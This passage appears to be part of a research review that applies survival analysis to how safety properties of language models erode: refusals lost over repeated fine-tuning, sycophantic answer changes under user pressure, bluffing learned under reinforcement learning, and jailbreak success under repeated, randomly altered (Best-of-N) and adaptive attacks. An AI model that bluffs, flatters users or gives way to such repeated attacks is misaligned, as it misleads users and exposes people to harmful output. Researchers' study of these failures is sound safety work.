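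### Erosion over successive tasks

Companies often adapt the same model several times, so the number of completed fine-tuning tasks is a natural measure of how long safety training lasts. In *SafeAnchor*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on medicine, law, programming, finance and science in turn. They used 5,000 examples and three passes through the data for each task, and repeated the whole sequence with five random seeds.

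The paper introducing SafeAnchor compares standard LoRA with three ways of protecting safety. One mixes safety examples into the data for each task. Another, SafeGrad, removes the part of each update that conflicts with safety training. SafeAnchor limits updates in safety-sensitive directions. After each task, it recalculates those directions, tests the model on 200 harmful requests, and briefly retrains the model if the refusal rate has fallen by more than 5%.

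The table gives the safety score after each task and, in brackets, the percentage drop from the previous score. All four sequences start at 91.4.

| Method | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard LoRA | 78.3 (14%) | 61.5 (21%) | 43.6 (29%) | 32.7 (25%) | 24.9 (24%) |
| Safety examples mixed in | 82.5 (10%) | 73.8 (11%) | 64.8 (12%) | 57.2 (12%) | 50.9 (11%) |
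| SafeGrad | 84.1 (8%) | 76.2 (9%) | 67.4 (12%) | 60.5 (10%) | 54.3 (10%) |
| SafeAnchor | 89.8 (2%) | 87.1 (3%) | 85.2 (2%) | 83.4 (2%) | 81.6 (2%) |

A constant percentage loss per task fits the three protected sequences well. A constant-loss curve drawn through the first and last scores comes within two points of every score for SafeGrad, 1.5 points for mixed-in safety examples and half a point for SafeAnchor. But SafeAnchor's score fell so little that a straight line fits equally well. For standard LoRA, the curve is almost eight points too low after the first task, because the percentage lost per task rose over the first three tasks and then fell.

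The safety score is the average of the refusal rate, a truthfulness score and a score for lack of social bias, so these percentages are not hazards of refusal. The standard model's score of 43.6 after three tasks is compatible with any refusal rate from 0% to 100%. To estimate a hazard, researchers would need the refusal results for each request after each task.

The standard model lost the most after training on programming, but this could also be because programming came third, not because of its subject. Guo, Wu and Yiu tried all six orders of the first three tasks, and the standard model always ended between 40.5 and 44.9. The order therefore hardly affects the final damage, but we can't tell from the final scores whether programming does more damage when it comes first.

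A comparison using SafeAnchor supports the idea that the sensitive directions move. SafeAnchor scored 80.1 after three tasks when it kept protecting the original directions, compared with 85.2 when it recalculated them. This is consistent with the prediction in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* that a fixed set of protected directions will become less effective, though a single final score can't show whether the damage accelerated.

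Other protections have been tested with only one task after safety training. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) treat safety training as the first task and a customer's fine-tuning as the second. They adapted several methods that keep a model from forgetting earlier tasks, and tested them on math, sentiment classification and programming. The best was Dark Experience Replay (DER), which stores harmful requests together with the safety-trained model's outputs and penalizes the new model for departing from those outputs. With only one later task, we can compare the total damage under different methods but can't tell whether the hazard rises or falls from task to task.

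Selecting training examples by their gradients can also reduce the damage to refusal, but doesn't reliably prevent it. Guo, Chen and colleagues trained Llama on the 100 harmless examples whose gradients conflicted least with refusal. For the model with 256 safety examples, this lowered the ASR from 83% with random examples to 54%, which cuts the cumulative hazard by about 56%. For the model with about 10,000 safety examples, choosing examples by a second ranking method raised the ASR from 63% with random examples to 71%.

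### Rebound or drift

Guo, Wu and Yiu cite earlier work that explains the erosion by "elasticity", a tendency of models to return to their pretraining behavior when someone trains them further. On this account, safety training stretches a spring and later training lets it contract. If the pull is proportional to the distance that remains,

ASR(t) = A × (1 − exp(−kt))

where A is the ASR of the model before any safety training and k sets the speed of the return. Damage is fastest at the start, so the pooled hazard falls. This is the same curve as for a group in which a share 1 − A of requests never fails and the others have a constant hazard k, so its shape alone can't show whether a model is elastic.

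The curve's final level is more informative. Under elasticity, fine-tuning on different harmless datasets should move the model toward the same ASR. The Llama model with 256 safety examples had an ASR of 71% after 100 examples of Dolly, another instruction dataset, and 86% after 100 examples of Alpaca. This difference counts slightly against a common endpoint, but the models may still have been changing. A better test would continue both runs until ASR levels off, then compare the final values with the pretrained model's ASR.

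The rival account is that weight changes simply accumulate until refusals break. Its prediction depends on how the changes add up. If unrelated tasks push the weights in random directions, the squared distance from the starting point grows in proportion to the number of tasks. If every update pushes the same way, the distance itself grows in proportion to the amount of training. With loss proportional to squared distance and exponential thresholds, the predictions are:

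| Account | Growth of alignment loss | Predicted hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Elastic rebound | Fast, then levels off | Falling |
| Drift in random directions | Proportional to t | Constant |
| Drift in one direction | Proportional to t² | Rising, shape 2 |
| Drift that bends into sensitive directions | Proportional to t⁴ | Rising, shape 4 |

The collapse within 100 examples fits elastic rebound, though heterogeneity could explain it equally well. Drift better fits the losses across successive tasks. If we treat the safety score as survival, the slope of ln H against ln t between the first and fifth tasks is 1.3 for standard LoRA and about 1.1 to 1.2 for the protected sequences. Rebound alone would not predict the standard model's growing losses over the first three tasks. The smaller losses afterward could mean that the score was approaching a floor. Both mechanisms could also be present, with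 a quick rebound within each task and slower drift from one task to the next, but scores taken only at the end of each task would not show this.

### How the wording of refusals affects retention

Many models refuse with the same few words. Zhang and colleagues found that half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers to harmful requests began with "I cannot provide information". They argue that models learn such phrases quickly but lose them easily, because the phrases have little connection to the content of the request. In one test, the training signal from a fixed refusal was about eight times as strong as that from an answer written for the specific request, and about as strong as that from an arbitrary fixed sentence.

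To compare wordings of refusals, they took models with no earlier safety training and trained them on 9,000 harmless and 1,000 harmful requests. The answers to the harmful requests were fixed refusals, the usual answers of a released chat model, or answers that explained why the request was harmful, a method the researchers call NEST. They then fine-tuned each model on 10,000 harmless examples. The table gives the share of harmful requests whose answers scored below 3 for harmfulness on a scale from 1 to 5.

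| Model | Wording of refusals | After safety training | After harmless fine-tuning | Share of safe answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Fixed | 51% | 25% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Usual | 53% | 36% | 32% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | NEST | 71% | 41% | 42% |
| Mistral-7B | Fixed | 76% | 14% | 82% |
| Mistral-7B | Usual | 82% | 27% | 67% |
| Mistral-7B | NEST | 89% | 30% | 67% |
| Llama-3-8B | Fixed | 58% | 20% | 65% |
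| Llama-3-8B | Usual | 62% | 31% | 50% |
| Llama-3-8B | NEST | 65% | 39% | 39% |

NEST produces the safest version of all three models at both points in time, and it always loses a smaller share of its safe answers than fixed refusals do. Compared with the usual wording, NEST retains a larger share on Llama, about the same on Mistral and a smaller share on Qwen, where it ends up safer only because it started safer.

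NEST's advantage over fixed refusals also held when Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama models on math problems. The refusal rate fell from 60.6% to 16.2% with fixed wording, a relative loss of 73%, and from 67.7% to 34.2% with NEST, a relative loss of 50%. The advantage nearly disappeared when they applied the same idea through preference optimization, with NEST and the standard training data leading to similar percentage losses in all three models tested.

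The experiments don't show which feature of the wording matters, because length, variety and connection to the request all changed together. Among the answers that a judge classified as refusals, those from NEST averaged 71 words and those from fixed wording averaged 17. The researchers also measured how improbable the safety-trained model's answers were under the original model. Less probable answers were associated with greater later damage, with correlations of 0.49 to 0.67 within each setting but only 0.28 across all settings.

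The wording of refusals could affect how the hazard changes over successive updates, as well as how large it is. If most refusals depend on the same opening words, one change in the weights could break many of them at once, while more varied refusals might fail at different times. The published results include only two tests per model, which is too few to show whether this happens.

Losses are also hard to compare because some requests are harder to protect than others. On Qwen, NEST starts with safe answers to 71% of the requests, and the usual wording with 53%. The additional requests that start with safe answers under NEST may be the hardest to protect, which would make its percentage loss look worse even if it protected every request better. Comparing only the requests that both versions answer safely at the start would remove this difference.

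## Honesty and consistency over long conversations

A long conversation can also make a model's answers worse, even though its weights stay fixed. Researchers who study conversations usually record every turn, so they can fit the survival models that fine-tuning studies lack the data for. There is much less evidence about honesty during further training.

### Eight rounds of pressure

In *Time-to-Inconsistency*, Li and colleagues gave nine models 700 questions from 39 subjects, including anatomy, law and statistics. They kept the conversations that began with a correct answer, then sent up to eight messages pressing the model to change it. The messages included "Are you sure?", insults aimed at the answer, claims of expertise, claims that most people disagreed, and suggestions of a particular wrong answer. They counted a conversation as failed at the first wrong answer and as right-censored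 if all eight answers were correct. The data cover 36,951 turns.

The team wanted to know whether changes in what the user writes affect the hazard. They converted each prompt into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and used the angle between two vectors to measure how much two prompts differ. With eₜ as the vector for prompt t, the drift measures are:

- Prompt-to-prompt drift: 1 − cos(eₜ₋₁, eₜ)
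- Context-to-prompt drift: 1 − cos(average of all earlier vectors, eₜ)
- Cumulative drift: the sum of all prompt-to-prompt drifts so far

They then fitted several survival models. Their Cox regressions use drift values updated at every turn. Accelerated-failure-time (AFT) models treat a characteristic as stretching or shrinking the whole lifetime, for example by doubling the median. A random survival forest averages many decision trees, each of which sorts conversations into groups with different survival. The table gives results for the 20% of conversations held out for testing.

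| Survival model | C-index | Integrated Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Cox | 0.861 | 0.344 |
| Cox, separate drift effects for each language model | 0.868 | 0.343 |
| Weibull AFT | 0.874 | 0.180 |
| Weibull AFT, separate drift effects | 0.869 | 0.175 |
| Log-logistic AFT | 0.874 | 0.187 |
| Random survival forest | 0.845 | 0.190 |

The C-index is the share of conversation pairs in which the model correctly predicts which one fails first, and random guessing gives 0.5. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted survival probability and the actual outcome, so lower is better.

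I doubt Li and colleagues' conclusion that AFT models do better because the risk of failure accelerates during a conversation. Predicting 50% for every conversation gives a Brier score of 0.25 (lower is better), but the Cox models score 0.305 at round 3 and about 0.445 at round 8. Cox regression can fit any pattern of risk over time, so scores this bad suggest a problem in how the team calculated the predictions. The log-normal AFT model's score of 0.000 at round 8 seems too good, since it would require almost perfect predictions unless the calculation left out the conversations that survived.

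The team also tested the assumption of proportional hazards. The effect of prompt-to-prompt drift varied over the rounds (p = 0.03 in the simpler Cox model and 0.02 in the other), but this does not show that the hazard itself rises. The Weibull AFT model also assumes proportional hazards, since its hazard is

h(t) = k × t^(k−1) × exp(−kμ)

where μ depends on the conversation's characteristics. The ratio between two conversations is therefore the same at every t. The Weibull model can't have won by dropping an assumption that it shares with Cox regression. What would settle the question is the fitted shape k, but the results tables compare only how well the models predict.

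### Adaptation or dropout

Greater prompt-to-prompt drift was associated with a higher hazard of failure, with published hazard ratios from 1.2 for Gemini to 4.6 for GPT-4o. The ratios were 1.1 to 3.1 for context-to-prompt drift, but only 0.2 to 0.8 for cumulative drift, so conversations that had already drifted further were less likely to fail next. Li and colleagues suggest that models adapt once a conversation has survived several shifts.

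The three drift measures overlap, which makes their separate hazard ratios hard to interpret. At the first follow-up, all three are equal. After that, each new jump counts toward both prompt-to-prompt and cumulative drift, so its effect combines both ratios. With ratios of 2.8 and 0.5, for example, a jump of one unit would multiply the hazard by only 1.4, before counting context-to-prompt drift.

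The follow-ups also come from eight fixed templates, so the size of a jump depends largely on which template follows which. A large jump may be harmful because of what the new message says. For instance, two templates name a wrong answer, which may be harder to resist than "Are you sure?"

Dropout could explain the apparent protection without any adaptation. Suppose half the conversations are weak and half are sturdy. A small jump makes 20% of weak conversations and 2% of sturdy ones fail, and a large jump triples both rates. We give 1,000 conversations a large jump at round 1 and another 1,000 a small one. At round 2, all of them get a small jump.

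| | Large jump first | Small jump first |
|---|---|---|
| Weak conversations intact after round 1 | 200 of 500 | 400 of 500 |
| Sturdy conversations intact after round 1 | 470 of 500 | 490 of 500 |
| Weak share of intact conversations | 30% | 45% |
| Hazard at round 2 | 7.4% | 10.1% |

The hazard ratio for cumulative drift is now about 0.73 because the large jump removed more of the fragile conversations. No conversation became more robust. More extreme differences between conversations could lower the ratio to 0.2.

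The simpler Cox model includes a frailty term meant to account for such differences. But the published ratios come from the model with separate drift effects, whose formula has no such term. The paper also contradicts itself on this point. It describes the quarter of conversations with the most cumulative drift as high-risk, with a median survival of 4.2 rounds, compared with more than 7.8 for low-risk conversations. (The medians differ slightly between survival models, so the team probably grouped conversations by predicted risk instead.)

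Dropout seems the safer explanation, because it assumes only that some answers are easier to overturn than others. An experiment could test this by writing the model's earlier answers for it. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) uses this technique for a single exchange, planting a verdict as if the model had given it and then sending an opinion, a challenge or a neutral message. If researchers planted correct answers for five rounds, no conversation could drop out before round six. They could then vary the earlier jumps at random and see whether cumulative drift still lowered the hazard. However, planted answers may be easier to overturn than the model's own.

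### What a wrong answer under pressure measures

Li and colleagues didn't test what the models believed, so their data can't show whether a model that gave a wrong answer was lying, had been persuaded or had picked it by chance.

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) measured how firmly a model held its answer before anyone challenged it. The study tested 13 checkpoints, from base models to released ones, on multiple-choice questions. The "gap" is how much higher the log-probability of the model's own answer is than that of a wrong one, and the "push" is how much the gap shrinks when someone suggests the wrong answer. The model switches to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the gap.

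Post-training made the gap between the models' first and second choices two to twenty times as large, but changed accuracy on most datasets by only a few points. A released model may therefore change its answer less often than its base model, even if the user's claim shifts both equally. Differences in how firmly models hold their answers also add heterogeneity, which could make the pooled hazard fall over the rounds.

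How firmly a model held an answer mattered much less once it had stated that answer. The models with later training adopted a user's wrong answer on 12–52% of the questions they could answer correctly when the user suggested it with the question, and on 61–100% when the user suggested it in reply to the model's answer. OLMo-2 then gave up all of its most firmly held answers. Yao and colleagues call this compliance, because a model that was weighing evidence would give up firmly held answers less readily than weakly held ones. This makes it less likely that OLMo-2 was sincerely persuaded, but it doesn't prove that the model was lying, since the experiment didn't test what it believed after the objection.

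### Keeping a commitment for 20 steps

*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* adapts the "marshmallow test", in which psychologists offered children one treat now or two if they waited. At each of 20 steps, an agent could claim one marshmallow, which ended the episode, or keep waiting for two. The researchers ran 84,540 episodes with eight models, varying the age and appetite of the character the agent played, whether the agent saw what other agents did, and whether it had to question itself before acting.

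Agents gave up in 17.6% of episodes, including 6.2% at the first step. The 14,025 recorded claims are only 16.6% of the episodes, so the 17.6% is probably an average over experimental conditions. By our calculation, the hazard averaged about 0.7% over the other 19 steps, one ninth of the hazard at step 1. If the hazard had been constant with the same final total, only 1% of agents would have given up at the first step. The slope of ln H against ln t between the first and last steps is about 0.4, far below the 1 that a constant hazard would give.

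The paper also reports that the agents that gave up did so after a median of about 17 steps. That can't be right, because agents would then have waited at least 17 steps on average, and the reported average is 16.5.

GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku had a low, nearly flat hazard. For Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the hazard was concentrated in the first few steps. Llama-3.1-8B and Devstral Small had an early peak and a second rise over the last six steps. The grouping is loose, because the paper lists Qwen3-235B as nearly flat in one place and early-peaking in another.

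To estimate what drives the hazard, the researchers used a logistic regression with one row for each agent at each step:

ln[h(t) / (1 − h(t))] = αₜ + βx

Here αₜ is a separate baseline for each step, and x describes the experimental condition and the model. Playing a child instead of an adult multiplied the odds of giving up by 8.65, which would turn a hazard of 1% into about 8%. Playing a senior multiplied the odds by 5.6. Agents that were neutral about marshmallows had about a quarter of the odds of giving up that agents that craved them had. Compulsory self-questioning raised the odds by 10%, and seeing other agents made no detectable difference. The regression uses the same baselines for all eight models, although their hazards clearly changed differently over time, so these figures are averages.

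Much of the early peak came from the characters. When the researchers removed them, the peak shrank and nearly all agents waited to the end. The mix of impulsive and patient characters may explain part of the fall in the pooled hazard, but it doesn't explain all of it, because the hazard also peaked early within some individual conditions.

Dropout affects one of the paper's plots, which tracks the average share of other agents that each remaining agent has seen give up. This average sometimes falls over time, even though the underlying count is cumulative. According to the paper, agents that see many others give up are more likely to do so themselves, which leaves agents that have seen fewer. Dropout also makes it harder to compare the agents' stated reasons. Among those that gave up, 0.8% contradicted themselves early in the episode and 2.8% late, but these are different agents, so the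 figures don't show that any agent became less coherent.

Keeping a commitment is related to honesty but is not the same thing. The rules let an agent claim its marshmallow at any time, so an agent that does so breaks no promise and says nothing false. A model told to play a child who craves marshmallows may even be following its instructions well. The agent would be dishonest if it told someone it would wait while planning not to.

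### When conditions change during the conversation

The distribution of inputs shifts when users switch topics or languages, when a model's input gets longer, and when a product attracts new groups of users. Survival models can include such a shift as a covariate that changes with time. In the regression above, x becomes xₜ, and each row contains the value that applied just before the outcome at that step. The table shows a conversation that switches to another language at turn 5 and fails at turn 6.

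| Turn | New language | Tokens before the answer | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 900 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 1,200 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 1,600 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 2,000 | 1 |

A common mistake is to give a whole conversation a single label, such as "switched language", when the switch happens partway through. For example, if 1,000 conversations each have a 10% chance of failing at every turn (the hazard), whatever the language, 656 are intact after four turns. If half of these switch language at turn 5, then by the end of turn 8, 34% of the conversations that switched have failed, compared with 68% of those that never did. Switching appears strongly protective only because a conversation had to survive four turns before it could switch. Recording each turn as a separate row, labelled with the language used at that turn, assigns the 344 early failures to the original language and gives the correct hazard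 of 10% for both languages.

Totals cause the same problem. If every jump between prompts has a drift of 0.4, a conversation that fails at the second follow-up has a total of 0.8, and one that lasts for all eight has a total of 3.2. High total drift then predicts long survival because longer conversations accumulate more drift. Li and colleagues' AFT models use drift summaries for whole conversations, so some of the models' accuracy may come from this error. The error matters for the monitor that Li and colleagues propose, which would warn of a failure several turns ahead. The monitor would have access only to the turns so far, so its designers have to train and test it on the values available at each turn.

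Some shifts are hard to separate from time. Context length grows with every turn, so in ordinary conversations it closely tracks the turn number. Researchers could separate the two by starting some conversations with a long document. The user population normally doesn't change within a conversation, but it may change from month to month. A company that measures durability in calendar time should therefore record which group each user belongs to. Otherwise, if more persistent users arrived, the model would seem to have declined.

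Users also react to what the model says. A user may push harder after a hesitant answer, and the hesitation may be a sign that the model is about to fail. Pressure would then appear to cause failures that were already likely. Choosing the next message at random avoids this bias.

A covariate's effect can change over a conversation, as well as its value. For example, a switch of language might matter a great deal at turn 2 and hardly at all at turn 8. To allow for this, a researcher can add the product of xₜ and the turn number to the regression.

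### Honesty under further training

No one has published an erosion curve for honesty comparable to those for refusal. Searches up to early December 2026 found no study that fine-tunes an honest model on ordinary data and reports, at several checkpoints, how often the model contradicts its own beliefs.

*Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is the closest match for ordinary fine-tuning. Shi and colleagues defined honesty as admitting ignorance, and fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions. Honesty fell substantially during this training, then recovered sharply within 60 gradient steps of training on examples of admitting ignorance. They published the curve only as a plot without values, so we can't calculate a hazard. After fine-tuning, linear probes could still separate answerable from unanswerable questions, even when the probes had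 been trained on the original model. The model seems to have kept information about which questions it couldn't answer but stopped expressing it, much as fine-tuned models can still detect harmful requests that they no longer refuse.

*Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) provides the most detailed figures, from reinforcement learning on logic puzzles. A model with 3 billion parameters had to say whether a conclusion followed from given facts and rules. It was rewarded for saying yes, even without a proof, but was rewarded for saying no only if it also correctly listed everything that did follow. The model could therefore safely bluff by saying yes to a false conclusion. Honesty here is the share of false conclusions that the model correctly rejects.

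The payoff ratio in the table is the expected reward for an honest attempt divided by the reward for a bluff. It uses the model's success rate before this training, except in the last row, which uses the rate before the proof-only training. If the ratio is below 1, bluffing earns more reward at first.

| Puzzles and payoff ratio | Honest at the start | Lowest point | After 160 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
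| Two-level proofs, 0.95 (four runs) | 99% | 6–48% | 68–85% |
| Three-level proofs, 0.92 (three runs) | 94% | 4–15% | 20–47% |
| Three-level proofs, 0.92, after training that paid only for proofs (three runs) | 97% | at least 67% | 78–82% |

In the middle row, honesty fell to 37–51% by step 20 and 4–15% by step 40. By our calculation, the slope of ln H against ln t between those steps was between 1.0 and 2.4, so the hazard was constant or rising. Honesty then partly recovered as the model got better at the puzzles and its honest attempts earned more reward, so these runs would need a multi-state model. When the reward for honest attempts was a lottery that ignored whether they were correct, honesty on the three-level puzzles ended at 0.2% or less. The last row shows that earlier training can greatly affect how long honesty lasts under the same reward.

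This is a narrow kind of honesty, tested under a reward designed to encourage bluffing, so we can infer little from the numbers about customers' fine-tuning. Bottman and Oblomkov also checked what the models believed, using a probe they had fitted before the training. In ten collapsed models, the probe still ranked true conclusions above false ones 92–99% of the time. But with its original cutoff, it classified 55–98% of the false conclusions as true, in agreement with the model's answers. The models clearly still distinguished true conclusions from false ones, but whether they "believed" the right answer depends on where one puts the cutoff.

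Other studies measure sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, which is only a partial proxy for dishonesty. Most compare stages of a developer's own training instead of following a finished model through later updates. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) found that sycophancy rose from the base model to the final one in all three model families tested, and that in two of them most of the rise came before preference optimization. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that sycophancy grew with the number of preference examples, and that at least 75,000 were needed to match the fully trained checkpoint. Because this experiment varied the amount of training data, it does not give a hazard rate.

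*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) follows runs through 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning. Sycophancy diverged depending on which values the reward emphasized or suppressed. By the end, 19 of the 20 runs with an emphasized value scored above the neutral baseline, and all 20 with a suppressed value scored below it, although most of the individual differences were within the margin of error. The scores are averages on a scale from 0 to 6, so a hazard rate can't be calculated from them.

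Further training can also make a model more honest. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tracked Qwen3-14B's honesty on the MASK benchmark during fine-tuning guided by internal probes. The honesty score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one type of probe and to 0.70 with another. Both figures come from the most honest checkpoint that kept at least 95% of the model's original usefulness, so they probably overstate the typical gain. The study used repeated measurements and a test of belief, which are both needed to plot how honesty erodes, but its training was designed to improve honesty.

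## Refusal under repeated jailbreak attempts

A model with fixed weights may still answer a harmful request if someone asks often enough. An attacker can resend the same prompt in a new conversation, send randomly altered versions of it, or adapt the approach after each refusal. The hazard for each request is constant by design for the first two methods, but it can rise or fall when the attacker adapts, and the result then depends on the attacker as well as the model. We calculated the hazards below from published figures.

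### The same prompt in a new conversation

Topol started a fresh conversation for every try, so the model had no record of earlier ones and each prompt's hazard stayed the same. If the pooled hazard falls in such a test, it must be because some prompts are easier to break than others.

The 60 prompts came from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, with 20 from each of three categories. Topol ran three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters on a laptop and stopped after the first jailbreak or the tenth try. A larger model judged the answers. An answer counted as a jailbreak if it contained specific, usable steps, even if the tested model had refused the final goal. The failure counts in the table are reconstructed from the published survival estimates.

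| Model | Failures, tries 1–5 | Failures, tries 6–10 | Hazard per try, 1–5 | Hazard per try, 6–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Mini | 26 of 60 | 5 of 34 | 11% | 3% |
| Llama 3.2 | 5 of 60 | 1 of 55 | 1.7% | 0.4% |
| Qwen 3 | 2 of 60 | 2 of 58 | 0.7% | 0.7% |

Phi-3 Mini's falling hazard is probably not due to chance. If the pooled hazard had been constant and the final total the same, there would have been about 18 failures in the first five attempts and 13 in the last five.

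Some of the mixing is between categories. By the fifth try, Phi-3 had failed on 15 of the 20 misinformation prompts but only 4 of the 20 about illegal activities. Differences between categories explain only part of the fall in hazard. If the 34 remaining prompts had kept the early pooled hazard, about 15 would have failed in the last five tries. Using a separate early hazard for each category lowers that number to 11 or 12, but only 5 actually failed. Most of the variation must therefore be between prompts in the same category.

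Topol interprets the early failures differently, as a "critical window where safety guardrails weaken", and suggests closer monitoring or context resets during that window. The design rules out this interpretation, because the model doesn't change between the first try and the sixth, and every try already begins with a reset. Topol also suggests making the model stricter with each try, which could help by lowering the chance that each later try succeeds. Limiting the number of tries would also help. For a prompt with a 5% chance per try, a limit of three tries instead of ten cuts the attacker's chance of success from 40% to 14%.

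The paper describes the hazards of Llama and Qwen as "largely constant", but these estimates are based on six failures for Llama and four for Qwen. Llama's estimated hazard fell by more than Phi-3's, from 1.7% to 0.4%, although with so few failures this could easily be chance. Qwen had two failures in each half, which is compatible with a constant hazard but also with one that fell or rose more than tenfold.

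The reported median times are misleading as well. Phi-3's is two tries, although the model was still refusing 57% of the prompts after five. The reported figure seems to be the median among only the prompts where refusal failed, which leaves out those the model kept refusing. The Kaplan–Meier median, which accounts for those prompts, lies between the sixth and tenth tries.

The judge agreed with human labels on 76.5% of 749 test cases, disagreed on 17.1% and was inconclusive on the rest. Its errors could easily make the estimated hazard too high or too low. They can't explain why the hazard falls over repeated tries of the same prompt, because a judge with fixed error rates changes the chance of a reported failure by the same amount on every try. The judge flagged only four of Qwen's nearly 600 answers, so false alarms can't have been common for that model, though all four could have been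 mistakes.

### Random variations and the power law

Repeating a request is much more effective when the prompt is randomly altered each time. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) sent up to 10,000 randomly altered versions of each of 159 HarmBench requests to several leading models. Some versions work better than others, but the researchers drew each one independently from the same distribution, so a given request had the same average chance of success on every try (a constant hazard).

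The pooled hazard was far from constant:

| Model | ASR after 100 tries | ASR after 10,000 | Hazard per try, 1–100 | Hazard per try, 101–10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41% | 78% | 0.53% | 0.010% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 89% | 0.69% | 0.015% |

For both models, the hazard fell by a factor of about 50. If Claude's early hazard had continued, it would have kept refusing only 0.5% of the requests through 1,000 tries. It actually kept refusing 22% through 10,000 tries.

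Hughes and colleagues found that the ASR after N tries closely followed a power law:

−ln(ASR) = a × N^(−b)

The constants a and b differ between models. Claude's two figures in the table give a b of about 0.28, so each tenfold increase in the number of tries roughly halves −ln(ASR).

When the ASR is close to 100%, −ln(ASR) is almost equal to the intact share S, so S falls roughly as a × N^(−b). The pooled hazard is then about b/N and is therefore ten times lower after 10,000 tries than after 1,000. Because the hazard keeps falling, S has no fixed half-life. With b = 0.28, the attacker must multiply the total number of tries by about 12 each time to halve S.

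Power laws fitted to the first 1,000 tries predicted the attack success rate (ASR) after 10,000 tries with an average error of 4.4 percentage points for text prompts. The forecasts were consistently too low for models that ended with a high ASR, and underestimating the ASR is more dangerous for a developer than overestimating it.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explained how constant hazards can add up to a power law. If p is the chance that one try succeeds on a given request, the request survives N tries with probability (1 − p)^N, which is close to exp(−pN) when p is small. The pooled survival is the average of this over all requests. Suppose the density of requests near p = 0 has the form C × p^(b−1). For large N, the average is then

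S(N) ≈ C × Γ(b) × N^(−b)

where Γ(b), the gamma function, is a fixed number for any given b. The reason is that after N tries, most of the remaining requests have a p below about 1/N, and the share of requests in that range is proportional to N^(−b). When b is below 1, the density grows without limit as p approaches zero, so there are always some much harder requests left. The paper also proves the converse: under mild conditions, a power law can arise only from a distribution with this kind of tail.

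Llama 3 8B is an exception that supports the explanation. Its ASR rose faster than any power law. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that every request succeeded against this model within the budget, so it had no tail of nearly unbreakable requests. If every request has at least some minimum chance of success per attempt, the pooled hazard stops falling at that minimum and survival becomes exponential.

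The curves for single requests also had the expected exponential shape, but this is weak evidence for a constant hazard. The usual estimator for such curves uses only the numbers of successes and failures, so it gives a nearly exponential curve whatever order they came in. The better argument for a constant hazard is that the tries are independent.

The curves from Hughes and colleagues have a related weakness. They estimated the ASR after a given number of tries by repeatedly drawing tries at random from each request's recorded run. If a run was recorded only up to its first success, a success on try 1,000 would move to around try 500 on average. The published curves may therefore rise too early, which would exaggerate the fall in the hazard.

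The automatic grader also stopped some runs too early, after flagging answers as harmful when human reviewers later decided they were not. These requests are right-censored at the attempt where the run stopped, but the curves count them as if every attempt up to the limit had failed. Hughes and colleagues say this created a false plateau for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.

It is harder to tell whether every refusal would eventually fail. If the model truly refused a request on all 10,000 tries, the zero-failure bound puts p below 3 in 10,000, and the bound's constant-hazard assumption is sound here. But the data can't distinguish a p of 1 in 100,000 from zero, so some requests may be immune to random alterations. Schaeffer and colleagues offer a better forecasting method that estimates the distribution of p first and then calculates the curve from it. In simulated data, this method estimated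 b with about a tenth of the relative error, but it still requires a guess about the shape of the distribution below the smallest p that the tests can detect.

Altering the prompts works better than only repeating them. After 500 tries at the usual temperature, altered prompts had got past three models' refusals on 24–68% of requests, 3.5 to 22 times as many as unchanged prompts had. At temperature zero, repeating unchanged prompts helped very little.

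An attacker also benefits from reusing a version of a prompt that has already worked. When the researchers sent a successful version again, it produced a harmful answer about 20% of the time, compared with an early pooled hazard of well under 1% per new version. The time to the first failure therefore does little to predict the time to the next, which could come within a few tries.

### Attackers who adapt

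Talokar and colleagues tested AI agents with an automated attacker that changed its approach after each refusal. One model drafted up to ten strategies for each harmful task, and another pursued each strategy for up to ten turns. Two judge models decided whether the agent had refused and whether it had completed the current step. An agent failed if it completed every step of any one strategy.

The paper plots discovery curves, which show the share of tasks with at least one success after a given number of strategies, or 1 − S. It does not print the values, but a separate table gives the ASR with and without hints about the agent's tools. Averaging the two gives these results for attacks in English:

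| Agent | ASR within ten strategies | Average hazard per strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next | 85% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 60% | 9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 44% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% | 3% |

The last column is the total risk spread evenly over ten strategies, so it can't show whether the hazard changed. The team's restricted-mean measure (RMJD) ranks the agents in much the same order. The order also stayed the same at different numbers of strategies, so timing added little information beyond the final ASR for ranking these five agents. Timing would matter more if two discovery curves crossed.

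The design doesn't guarantee a constant hazard, even for a single task. The model that drafts the strategies may list the most effective ones first, which would make the hazard fall over the list. The attacker also adapts within a strategy, so the hazard per turn could rise as it adjusts its prompts to the agent's replies. Trying the strategies in random order would remove the effect of list order. Repeating each task with new lists would then show how much of any remaining fall comes from differences between tasks.

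Talokar and colleagues planned every attack in English and carried it out in seven languages. To compare the languages, they used Cox regression with a separate baseline hazard for each harmful task, which compares them only on the same task. The table gives 95% intervals for the hazard ratio relative to English.

| Language | Qwen3-Next | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 0.76–1.20 | 0.73–1.38 | 0.84–1.29 |
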